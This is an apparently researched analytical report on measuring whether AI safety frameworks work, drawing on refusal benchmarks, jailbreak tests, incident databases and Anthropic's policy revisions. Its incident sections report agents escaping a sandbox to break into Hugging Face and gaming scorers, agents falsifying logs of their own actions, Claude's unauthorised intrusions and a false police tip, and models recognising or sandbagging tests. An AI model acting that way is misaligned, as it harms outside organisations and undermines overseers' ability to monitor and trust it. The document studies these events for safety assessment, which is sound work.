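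Scores also change quickly. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote 542 biology questions and put them to 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Within three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30 per cent, after Google added refusals to the service customers use to access the model. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less often, and Claude Opus 4.8's refusals hardly changed. All four developers had safety frameworks throughout, so having a framework can't explain why their models' refusals changed in different directions.

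The security company F5 recorded an even bigger swing in xAI's ranking. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* (F5, August 2026) ranked Grok 4.5 last for security. In a later edition of the ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, another xAI model, Grok 4.7 High, came third with 93.31, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 93.05 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max with 92.31. Alibaba has no published framework, but its model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5, though almost six points below Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's highest-scoring model. F5 sells AI security products, and its test covers much more than the catastrophic risks that most frameworks address. Still, anyone who quotes FAR.AI's July results as a settled ranking of the companies should also explain F5's results.

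### Open and closed models

Safeguards depend heavily on whether a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download or keeps them and sells access. A company that hosts its own model can put filters around it and fix weaknesses as they appear. AISI warns that after a company releases the weights, users can remove the safeguards and the company can't get the copies back.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all release their models' weights, and none of them has published a safety framework. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework for it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A simple comparison of companies with and without frameworks is therefore partly a comparison of closed models with open ones.

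The design of a test can widen this gap. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, launched a safety index that combines five tests. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what a determined attacker would face, but it means that only the closed models' scores include the effect of any filters around the model. The index also includes harmless questions to avoid another common distortion, in which a model that refused everything would come first.

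Three companies with frameworks (NVIDIA, Microsoft and Naver) were among the partners at the launch, and Artificial Analysis chose to start with the harms that its industry partners considered most worrying. This could tilt a comparison towards the risks that companies with frameworks already work on, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Gray Swan was also a partner, so the two December projects are not entirely independent.

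Results conflict on whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker. SecureBio found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, however, finds open and closed models about equally safe overall, with open models clearly behind only on biological risks.

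We would expect that last pattern if frameworks worked, because biological weapons are a central concern of the frameworks and most of the open-weight developers don't have a framework. But we would also expect it if frameworks did nothing, because companies with closed models have built extra filters mainly for biology, and a developer can't make people who download its weights keep such a filter on.

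A researcher could try to solve the problem by comparing only equally open models. In December 2026 Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, did this with 15 open-weight models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to the models as tasks in an isolated environment. On average the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6 per cent, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4 per cent and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2 per cent.

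None of these three developers was among the twelve companies with frameworks at the end of 2025. So the compliance rate varies twelvefold among companies without frameworks. Safeguards also vary greatly among the four companies with frameworks in FAR.AI's test. A company can evidently train a model to refuse most dangerous requests without publishing a policy about it.

Holding openness constant may also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. Under its framework, Meta doesn't release a model that it rates "high". If a company keeps a model's weights private because of a rule like this, openness is a mediator, and comparing only closed models would hide that benefit of the framework. If the company keeps them private because it wants to sell access, openness is a confounder and the researcher should adjust for it. A company may have both motives.

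### Covered and uncovered risks inside one lab

Comparing two risk areas within a single model holds constant the company's staff, money, leadership and openness. If a framework improves safeguards, they should be stronger against the risks it covers than against those it leaves out. AISI's experts found roughly this contrast in one model, which took them much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other misuse, partly because companies design some filters for a single type of request.

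The 500 expert attacks on Grok 4.5 produced no universal jailbreak in biology. Each of the 385 that worked must therefore have worked in at least one of the other four areas, an average of at least 96 per area. In biology, Grok 4.5 did as well as Claude Fable 5, although xAI's framework had scored less than half as high as Anthropic's.

The zero may make xAI's safeguards look stronger than they are, because the automatic graders were less reliable in biology. Timm and colleagues had people check a sample, which showed that the graders had missed 33 per cent of the successful attacks in biology but only 11.4 per cent in cyber. If the graders missed the same share of every attack's successes, they would record an attack that worked on every biology request as working on about 67 per cent of them, which is below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal.

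Timm and colleagues had already tested an earlier model, Grok 4.3, with the same expert attacks. Including it in the comparison removes some of this problem, because the same graders marked both models. The comparison is then a difference-in-differences, with risk areas instead of companies as the groups.

| Area | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Each of the other four | some number | about the same or more | about 0 or higher |

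The estimate is the change in biology minus the change elsewhere:

(0 − 10) − (about 0 or higher) = about −10 or lower

So the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell by at least about 10 per 500 attacks, relative to the other areas. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the two models had been equally easy to break and the attacks were independent, there would have been about a one in a thousand chance of all ten successes falling on the older model. The attacks share components, so the true chance is somewhat higher.

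The calculation assumes that biology would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other areas. If that is right, the estimate measures the effect of whatever xAI did for biology alone between the two models. It doesn't measure the effect of xAI's framework, which dates from August 2025 and predates both models. The framework may have led to the work on biology after a delay, but the test results can't show whether it did.

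The main rival explanation is that labs write frameworks about the risks they already care about. Suppose xAI's leaders worried most about biological weapons. They would have put biology in the framework and also told their engineers to fix it first, so biology would have improved even without the framework. Comparing areas within xAI removes any general difference between xAI and other companies, but xAI's special concern about one area would still confound the comparison.

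The other four areas are also a poor comparison group, because the framework didn't clearly leave them out. xAI's draft framework included thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests, so xAI had at least considered cyber risks. Yet cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest area, where FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $24. If writing about a risk were enough to produce good safeguards, cyber should have improved too. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post on an earlier Grok model, noted that the model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent, and suggested that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

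Biology may be easier to protect. AISI observes that companies can more easily block types of requests that have few harmless uses, and much ordinary security work resembles hacking. Moving staff between areas could also mislead us. If xAI improved its biology safeguards by taking engineers away from cyber, the move would have weakened its cyber safeguards, and the calculation would count that damage as a benefit to biology.

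Models from companies without frameworks can show how much compliance differs between risks when no framework is involved. Frameworks often cover cyberattacks but rarely cover ordinary fraud. Arena's 15 open-weight models complied with 11.6 per cent of requests for cyberattacks and 18.9 per cent of fraud requests, a gap of 7.3 points. At least three of these models came from companies outside the twelve with frameworks, so a gap of this size can probably arise without a framework.

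Suppose an adopter's model complied with 10 per cent of fraud requests and 1 per cent of cyberattack requests. Its gap would be 9 points, and subtracting the 7.3 points we might expect anyway would leave only 1.7 points to attribute to the framework. But the model would comply with fraud requests ten times as often as with cyberattack requests, compared with 1.6 times for Arena's models, and by that measure the framework would appear to matter a lot. Because the result depends on whether the researcher subtracts or divides, the researcher should choose the method before seeing the data.

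Researchers can make a similar comparison between models on either side of a threshold. If a framework requires stronger filters once a model reaches a certain ability in biology, resistance to biological misuse should jump at that point, while resistance to fraud should not. AISI found that capability by itself adds little robustness, so a slight increase in capability probably wouldn't explain such a jump. But a company that isn't sure whether a model has crossed the threshold may apply the filters anyway, as Anthropic did in 2025, and then the threshold doesn't clearly separate models with the filters from those without them. A jump would also show only that the company followed its rule, not that the rule made a difference, because the company might have protected its most dangerous models first without one.

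### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. AISI reports that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. They can also deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities when instructed to, though AISI had not found a model doing this unprompted. BISI warns in *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, that gaming of evaluations makes pre-release tests less reliable.

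If every model behaved better under test by the same proportion, the scores would be too good but the ranking would stay the same, whereas the ranking can reverse if some models recognise tests more often than others. Suppose one company's agent cheats on 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises half of all tests and never cheats on those. It will score 5 per cent. A rival's agent that cheats on 8 per cent of real tasks and never recognises a test will score 8 per cent and look worse. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, and several of the most capable models come from companies with safety frameworks, so this error could make those companies look safer than they are.

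Models that suspect they are being tested are likely to be a bigger problem for Gray Swan's cheating test than for FAR.AI's jailbreaks. A separate filter that reads requests and answers will block a dangerous answer whether or not the main model suspects a test, but there may be no similar safeguard to stop an agent from taking a shortcut. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that models can't learn the answers from training data, but a model may still notice that a task looks artificial.

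Recognition could also interfere with the threshold comparison. A model that hid its ability in biology would fall below the threshold and get weaker filters, and a researcher would then count one of the most dangerous models among those that supposedly didn't need protection.

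## Incident records and who reports them

An incident record contains things that models really did, so it avoids some of the artificiality of a test. But an event gets into the record only after several steps. It happens, someone notices it, someone who knows about it makes it public, and a database files it. Some incidents drop out at each step:

recorded incidents = incidents × share noticed × share of those disclosed × share of those filed

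A lab that has ten incidents, notices half of them and discloses 60 per cent of those will have at most three on record. Another lab with ten incidents might have nine on record. The difference is detection bias, which comes from how hard each lab looks for incidents and how many it discloses.

### How the safer group can look worse

In the example of the ten invented labs, the adopters averaged 4.2 incidents a year and the others 8.8. If the adopters disclose 80 per cent of their incidents and the others disclose 30 per cent, the recorded averages are 3.4 and 2.6. Anyone comparing the records would conclude that the adopters are more dangerous. The order reverses whenever the adopters' disclosure rate is more than 2.1 times the others', because the others actually have about 2.1 times as many incidents.

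A framework may itself increase disclosure. Without their frameworks, the adopters would have had 5.2 incidents each. If they had disclosed only 30 per cent of those, about 1.6 would be on record. With their frameworks, they have 4.2 incidents each and 3.4 on record. In that case, the frameworks prevented one incident per lab but more than doubled the number made public.

Nobody knows the disclosure rates, because calculating them would require a count of undisclosed incidents, so researchers can't divide by them to recover the true averages. Guessing a range doesn't help much. If the adopters disclose between 60 and 100 per cent of their incidents, and the others between 20 and 60 per cent, the true averages could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.6 for the adopters and from 4.4 to 13.2 for the others. These ranges overlap, so we couldn't say which group was safer.

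### Hospitals that look harder find more

Medicine has much better data on this problem. Bilimoria and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, studied blood clots after major surgery at 2,786 American hospitals. They sorted the hospitals into quarters by how often doctors ordered scans for clots. For every 1,000 patients, the hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5 clots, while those that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5.

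Hospitals that scored well on general measures of quality gave patients the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than low-scoring hospitals, but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8). The most likely reason is that many clots cause no symptoms, so hospitals that don't scan for them miss them. Part of the link between scans and clots could exist because doctors order scans when they suspect a clot, although the study adjusted for differences in patients' risk.

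Staff reports have a similar weakness. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. About 70 per cent of the incidents had harmed nobody, and fewer than 1 per cent had caused severe harm or death. Hospitals whose staff reported more incidents did not have higher death rates, and they faced fewer legal claims per bed. Staff tended to report more where they said the hospital kept reports confidential and told them the outcome, but these correlations were weak. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

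A high number of incident reports at a hospital can reflect vigilance, danger or both, so it does not show that the hospital is safer. AI labs are harder to compare than hospitals because there are far fewer of them and they have no common reporting system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off its usual filters against hacking and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

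The agents found one through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They also used it to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible problems and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

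Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, less than a week after OpenAI's own agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

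OpenAI discovered the intrusion at Hugging Face partly by luck. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on 19 July in OpenAI's own systems, where agents were carrying out a separate attack. Staff followed up the alert and found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, two days after the alert and ten days after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

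Several people at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem weeks before the company identified the incident. Around 26 May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

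OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and invited two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes in a summary with the same title that the agreement excluded from the study both the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

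METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits for its experiments. It acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Still, we can't determine from the best outside account of the incident whether OpenAI should have caught it in May.

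There is little sign that we know about the break-in because of a framework. OpenAI presents its disclosures as sharing lessons with the industry, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls OpenAI's first account voluntary. But OpenAI had little choice by then, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in publicly and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation.

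### Anthropic's late discoveries

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during hacking tests. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look, which would mean that one lab's disclosure led to another's. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) says in its headline that two of the three companies had not noticed. If Anthropic had not disclosed them, those two break-ins would probably never have entered any record.

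Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the number of known incidents depends on the search. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its total rose from three to four in six weeks because it examined more transcripts, and a lab that never searched would have a total of zero.

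On 9 October Anthropic published a report on milder events, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these events had done very little harm.

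One event soon became public in more detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

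According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Those 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help it notice sooner, and a stricter disclosure rule would make it report sooner. But without Anthropic's report, the tip would still be considered ordinary spam.

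Anthropic carried out this investigation itself. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House, but withheld the organisations' names from the public, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible reason, but withholding the names makes the report harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic describes the October report as an addition to the risk reports that its scaling policy requires every three to six months. It doesn't present the policy as the reason for this report. The policy might have helped indirectly, since Anthropic already needed staff who could write risk reports.

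### What outsiders found at xAI

Outsiders exposed the best-known incident of the past year at xAI, which also has a framework but discloses less. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found they could ask Grok, xAI's model, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the model had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. British and Californian authorities opened investigations in January.

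This came to light within days, compared with almost three months for the Philadelphia tip, but xAI deserves little credit for the speed. Grok was posting many of the images publicly, where victims and journalists could see them and researchers could count them. Nobody outside xAI could have seen an agent misbehave in a private test. The incident is also weak evidence about whether xAI's framework works, because it didn't involve the catastrophic risks that frameworks mostly address.

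When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from their test environments. KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't mean nothing had happened there. Meta later disclosed an incident too, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones.

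### Counting incidents and dividing them

Whoever runs a database of these reports has to decide what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as 41 servers on which agents ran their own code, or as 700 agents misbehaving. The OECD's database covers Claude's access to three organisations in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, and the entry is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. A researcher counting entries by month would record one incident in September instead of three in the spring and summer.

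Comparing incident counts also requires knowing how much each lab's agents were used. A lab with four incidents in 100 million hours of agents' work has one-fifth the incident rate of a lab with two in 10 million hours. Labs don't routinely publish agent hours, and the number of users is a poor substitute, because one customer may ask a few questions a week while another runs hundreds of agents all night.

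Anthropic's incidents are unusual because they can be stated as rates, and the rate depends heavily on which transcripts or test runs are counted. The first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million, or one in about 120 million. In a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All three rates are for Claude, and they differ so much mainly because AISI had given the model a hacking task, an internet connection and no cyber safeguards, whereas most of the 481 million transcripts gave it little opportunity to break into anything.

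Differences in capability make incident rates even harder to compare. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited previously unknown software flaws. A weaker model with the same inclinations would have stayed inside the test environment, and its developer would have no such incident on record. Dividing the rates by capability wouldn't fix this, because incidents of this kind are impossible until a model is good enough at hacking, and then many become possible.

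Frameworks can even create opportunities for incidents. They commit companies to testing for dangerous abilities, and testers usually turn off filters to see what a model can do. The Hugging Face attack, Claude's four break-ins and the actions that AISI observed all happened in hacking tests of this kind. A lab that never ran such tests couldn't have had these incidents, though it also wouldn't know what its models could do. If a framework required the test, a researcher should count the incident against the framework and weigh it alongside any harm that the testing prevented.

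The catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent provide almost no data. If twelve companies have each had a framework for two years without a catastrophe, those 24 company-years are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to about 12 per cent per company. That would be alarmingly high.

Waiting longer adds evidence only slowly. Suppose frameworks cut each company's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would be a great success. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be 55 per cent for twelve companies with frameworks and 30 per cent for twelve without. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the frameworks had worked. Researchers count near misses instead because they are more common. But outsiders are less likely to hear about a near miss than about a disaster,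 so detection bias is worst for the events that researchers can count.

### What the law makes labs report

If every lab had to report the same kinds of incident, the records would be easier to compare. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena explain that New York and Illinois define the term identically in their own laws. It covers four situations:

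- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. California State Assembly staff, in their analysis of the bill, describe such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
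- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. KQED's report that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is probably too simple, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the incident might meet this part of the definition. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and thought a greater risk of catastrophe would be hardest to establish.

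Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings came out sixteen days later and strengthen the case for deception. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions, though mostly to fool an automatic scorer. Greenblatt says they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. As for the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI itself later called the autonomous hacking abilities involved "a critical shift in the security landscape". The state might have reached the same decision with this evidence, but it would have been better informed. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law because a developer has to know a great deal about an incident before it must report it, even though the purpose of a report is to produce that knowledge.

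OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Large developers already have to send the state regular summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. Like the incident reports, these summaries go to a state office, not the public, so by themselves they don't give outside researchers anything to compare.

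A stronger law could make the comparison fair without uncovering every incident. If all ten invented labs disclosed 80 per cent of their incidents, the recorded averages would be 3.4 for the adopters and 7.0 for the others, and the ratio between them would still be the true 2.1. But the law can only make labs disclose incidents they have noticed. Arnold and Llerena warn that a badly designed duty to report can give companies a reason to assess their risks less carefully. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, which might make companies more candid but would make it impossible to compare one with another.

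### What a single incident can show

A thorough investigation of one incident can show whether a safeguard existed and whether it worked, without any comparison group. OpenAI's technical report provides this kind of detail about the Hugging Face attack.

| Safeguard | State before the attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | In place | Agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws in Artifactory |
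| Security monitoring | In place | It raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but testing continued or soon resumed |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Focused on internal coding, less on research | OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Filters against hacking | Switched off for the test | OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe |

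The isolation failed technically, whereas the security monitoring detected trouble but the people who responded underestimated it. More sensitive alarms might not have helped much if staff had treated them the same way. The last two rows of the table depend on OpenAI's judgement of what would have happened, which METR and Redwood did not check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. Without them, it is harder to judge how far the test itself pushed the agents towards cheating.

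To learn something about the framework, an investigator would have to compare these findings with what the company had promised. If a framework promised to monitor every agent in testing and an investigation found that nobody had done so, the framework hadn't secured that protection. If the company had kept every promise and the attack succeeded anyway, the promises were too weak, or they might not have covered the situation. All twelve published frameworks provide for safeguards on released models, but the model behind most of this attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

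Incidents are a biased sample of how safeguards perform, because a safeguard that works usually leaves no incident to investigate. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent trying to reach the internet. The agent then got around them through Artifactory, and the public knows about the block only because of the break-in that followed.

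## The same lab before and after its framework changed

Comparing one lab with its own past avoids many of the problems of comparing different labs. Anthropic had the same founders in 2026 as in 2024. If their attitude to risk didn't change, it can't explain why the company acted differently in 2026.

Suppose a lab's incidents in a year are the sum of a part due to its stable traits, a part due to everything that varies from year to year, and the effect of its framework. Subtracting the year before the framework from the year after it gives

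change in incidents = framework effect + change in everything else

Comparing a lab with itself before and after its framework changed cancels out the effects of the lab's stable traits, even those nobody can measure. This is a big advantage if the main confounder is the lab's long-standing caution.

A great deal changes at an AI company within a year. Its models become more capable, its rivals catch up or fall behind, and people leave and join. A researcher who studies only one lab has no comparison group for estimating how much would have changed without the new framework.

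Comparing a lab before and after a framework change can mislead, and Anthropic's record in 2026 is an example. On 24 February the company published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause. It later disclosed four break-ins by Claude, one in January and three between April and July. The rate was about one every 53 days both before and after the change, because the first period, from 1 January, lasted 54 days and the second, to the end of July, lasted 158. Without the lengths of the periods, the counts might suggest that the weaker policy did harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the April to July incidents to a more mundane cause, an outside company's misconfigured test environment, which let the models reach the internet.

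A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real effect because it ends too early. A promise to stop at some threshold changes little while a company's models are far below it, so dropping the promise also changes little at first. The effect comes later, when the models reach the threshold.

### Evidence that fits only one explanation

Political scientists who study a single decision often use process tracing. They reconstruct how people reached the decision and look for evidence that they would expect under one explanation but not under its rivals. The value of a piece of evidence depends on a ratio:

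new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the framework drove the decision ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a framework made a company install a filter, and the company then publishes a blog post crediting the framework. The chance of such a post might be 90 per cent if the framework was responsible and 60 per cent if it wasn't, since companies like to credit their own policies. The post would then raise the odds to only 1.5 to 1.

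Suppose the investigator instead finds minutes of a meeting at which a product manager asked to launch without the filter and an official refused because of the framework. Many arguments like this leave no record, so the chance of finding minutes might be 30 per cent if the framework was responsible and 2 per cent if it wasn't. Finding them would then raise the odds that the framework was responsible from even to 15 to 1. Not finding them would lower the odds only slightly, to about 0.7 to 1.

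A launch delayed because a required safeguard wasn't ready would be similarly good evidence, as would a budget request that cites the framework or a plan from before the framework with weaker safeguards. Companies rarely publish such things. Most of the available evidence is testimony, so it matters what the people giving it stand to gain.

### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy had a series of ascending AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with required safeguards. Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. ASL-3 combined a deployment standard, meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, with a security standard, meant to prevent theft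 of the model's weights. Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic built the classifiers that have since done well in outside tests. To meet the security standard, it put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. A large model's weights are a very large file, so a thief who has to copy them slowly is more likely to get caught.

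Anthropic calls the burden on its operations "reasonable" but doesn't quantify it. Karnofsky says it mostly took up people's time and attention. He worries that the emphasis on weights and data limits led the company to neglect ordinary security work that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers protecting against such theft unrealistic in the time available. If the standard excluded it, he believes Anthropic would probably have met the standard even without the data limits.

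He claims that the classifiers would have been weaker without the policy. One reason he gives is that researchers prioritized them largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

We might expect a designer of the policy to praise it, but Karnofsky also credits it with effects that he partly regrets. If Anthropic had just followed its own judgement about security, it might well have spent less on the data limits and more on routine work. This suggests that the policy did change what people worked on, for better and worse. (Karnofsky was also explaining why the old policy needed replacing, so examples of misdirected effort helped his argument.)

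He also gives evidence that is hard to explain without a published policy. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, staff wrote a report for the board and the public on why the safeguards met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed changing the classifiers or exempting a customer, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. A company that had built the same classifiers without a published policy would not have had that argument against weakening them.

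The similar precautions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took in 2025 could have come from a shared risk, from those companies' own frameworks, or from Anthropic's influence, since Anthropic believes it inspired both frameworks.

### Two companies and two ambiguous thresholds

Anthropic's policy didn't by itself settle whether to activate the safeguards for Opus 4. The company activated them without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, though it could have tried to use that doubt as a reason to wait. It also supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

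OpenAI resolved an ambiguity in the opposite way in February 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI's new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating seemed to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, both concluded that the wording was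 clear.

If Gallagher is right, a framework's effect depends partly on how cautiously the company reads it. In the example of the ten invented labs, a framework prevented one incident a year at any lab that had one. In reality, a vague rule might prevent two a year at a cautious lab, where staff apply it when in doubt, and none at a careless lab, where they look for an exception. Karnofsky's testimony about Anthropic would then be weak evidence of what the same document would do at another company.

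### What Anthropic kept and dropped in version 3

Nine months after activating the stronger safeguards, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The table follows the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if the required safeguards weren't ready | No promise |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
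| Theft of weights by governments' hackers | Stronger security at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A case that the risks are acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Work towards published goals, once a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Reports on risk | Mostly about particular models | An overall assessment every three to six months |

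Anthropic kept the protections it had already built and dropped or softened several that it hadn't. We would expect this pattern if the company abandoned promises because they were about to become burdensome, but also if it had learned which promises it could keep.

Anthropic's explanation comes close to confirming that the old rules were about to constrain it. The company says that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and that it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the levels where those requirements would apply. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within about two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting releases so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought either would be a mistake if rivals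 carried on.

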